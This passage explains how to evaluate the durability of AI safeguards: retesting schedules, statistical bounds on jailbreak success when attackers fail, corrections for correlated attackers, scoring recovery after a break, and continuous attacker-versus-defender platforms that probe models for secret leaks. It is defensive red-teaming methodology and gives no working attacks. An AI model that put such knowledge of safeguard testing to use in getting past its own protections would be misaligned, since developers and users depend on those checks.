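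Repairs also take time. Clymer and colleagues assume, for illustration, that a developer needs a month to correct a weakened safeguard, so the developer has to act on a forecast of the risk one month ahead. With a half-life of 10 months, the test is then due after 2.2 months instead of 3.2.

The formula also works for defenses that fail all at once, if h is the time in which half of a group of similar defenses break and the risk of a break stays constant. An owner who tests after 0.32 × h then accepts a 20% chance that somebody has already broken the defense. If somebody has, the break will have been open for about half the interval on average.

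No practical testing schedule is frequent enough for safeguards that an expert can jailbreak within a working day. In Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical example, the developer's red team therefore keeps working after release and monitors social media and black markets for new methods. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* suggests a program that pays people to report jailbreaks, which would also give early warning. Scheduled tests are still useful for comparing one round with the next.

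### When nobody breaks the defense

Suppose n attackers try to break a defense and all fail. If each had the same independent chance p of success, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 100 failed attackers, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%, and with 300 it could be as high as 1%. For small groups the approximation is slightly too high, giving 30% for ten attackers when the exact figure is 26%. FAR.AI uses the same rule for its lower bounds, which put the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at more than $14,200.

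A popular model can still be broken many times when the upper bound on an attacker's chance of success is small. If 1,000 people attack it and each has a 3% chance, about 30 will succeed. The bound also applies only to people like those who took part, with the same budget. A hundred failures by beginners are weak evidence of what an expert could do.

Attackers are rarely independent, because they read the same papers, use the same tools and copy each other's successes. A hundred people who all try the same five methods test only five methods. Counting attempts overstates the variety of attacks even more than counting people does. In the Gray Swan contest, four of the five most widely applicable attack templates each came from a single user who submitted many small variations.

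Survey statisticians have a standard correction for overlapping evidence. If the average correlation between attackers' results is ρ, then n attackers are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With 100 attackers and a correlation of just 0.1, the effective number is about 9, and the upper bound on the success rate rises from 3% to 28%. Evaluators can't estimate ρ from the results if everyone failed, but they can look at how much the methods overlapped. FAR.AI does this with successful jailbreaks, giving less weight to those that share techniques. Organizers can also reduce the overlap by recruiting teams with different backgrounds and keeping successful methods secret until the round ends.

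### Scoring recovery

Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* that researchers should also judge a defense by how quickly it recovers after a break. They start from the weakness of image classifiers against unfamiliar attacks. In an earlier benchmark of many attack types, the best method was only 3.3% accurate against the worst of them. Dai and colleagues doubt that one fixed model can ever withstand all future attacks.

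Their alternative, adversarial resilience, has four conditions. The defense must keep its error on known attack types below a limit, δk. When a new type appears, the defense's error on it may be higher, up to a looser limit, δu. Within a set time, Δt, an updated version must bring that error down to δk. Accuracy on ordinary inputs must stay high throughout.

SpamAssassin 3.3.0 would have failed the first condition of this test because it missed old spam, some of which its predecessor had caught. SECRET's retrained malware detector would have failed the last condition because it flagged most clean Windows programs.

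Recovery matters because harm depends on how long a break stays open. A defense that holds for 12 months and then takes 3 months to repair would look better on a survival curve than one that holds for 2 months and takes 2 days to repair. Yet the first would be open to attack 20% of the time, and the second about 3%. Quick repair matters less where a single successful attack can do lasting damage, because fixing the defense doesn't undo the harm if someone has already obtained usable instructions for a biological weapon.

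To score recovery, an evaluator could report an attack to the developer, time the repair, and test the repaired system on new attacks of the same type, older attacks and harmless requests. The new attacks are essential because the definition of recovery covers every attack of that type, so a filter that blocks only the reported wording would not meet it. The evaluator also has to decide how much to tell the developer about the attack. Dai and colleagues distinguish a defender who learns how the new attack works from one who sees only examples of it. The second case is harder and closer to practice.

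Clymer and colleagues give their hypothetical developer a system that adds newly discovered jailbreaks to its training data and updates its models every 24 hours. The LLMail-Inject organizers revised real defenses between phases, but they did not measure how long a repair took.

### Continuous contests

Researchers can also let attackers and defenders face each other round after round without waiting for the next edition. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) presents a platform that connects any attacking program and any defending program to the same language model. Participants only exchange messages, so the platform can include commercial products whose weights are private. Several earlier systems exclude such products because they train an attacker and a defender against each other by updating the weights of both.

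In each round, the attacker writes a prompt for the target model, and the defender blocks it, rewrites it or lets it through. The defender may also edit the model's reply. Another language model judges the result. The platform gives the target model known artificial secrets to protect, which helps separate real leaks from invented ones. After each round, the platform can send both sides hints about what worked to help them adapt.

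ACEA also generates the model's reply to prompts that the defender blocked. The judge scores this undelivered reply, which shows whether the blocked attack was dangerous or harmless. The platform also records whether the defender or the model itself stopped the attack. In one run of 30 rounds, a deliberately minimal defense had a perfect defense rate without blocking anything, because the model refused every request unaided. The same happened with a second model. The markers that Nasr and colleagues tested had looked strong for the same reason.

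Continuous play produces more data than an annual contest, but many rounds between the same two programs are far from independent. The attacker may run out of new attacks, and the platform doesn't stop automatically when this happens. Participants can also ignore the hints. Organizers would have to check that the attacker was still changing its methods before treating a long run of blocked attacks as evidence that the defense is durable.
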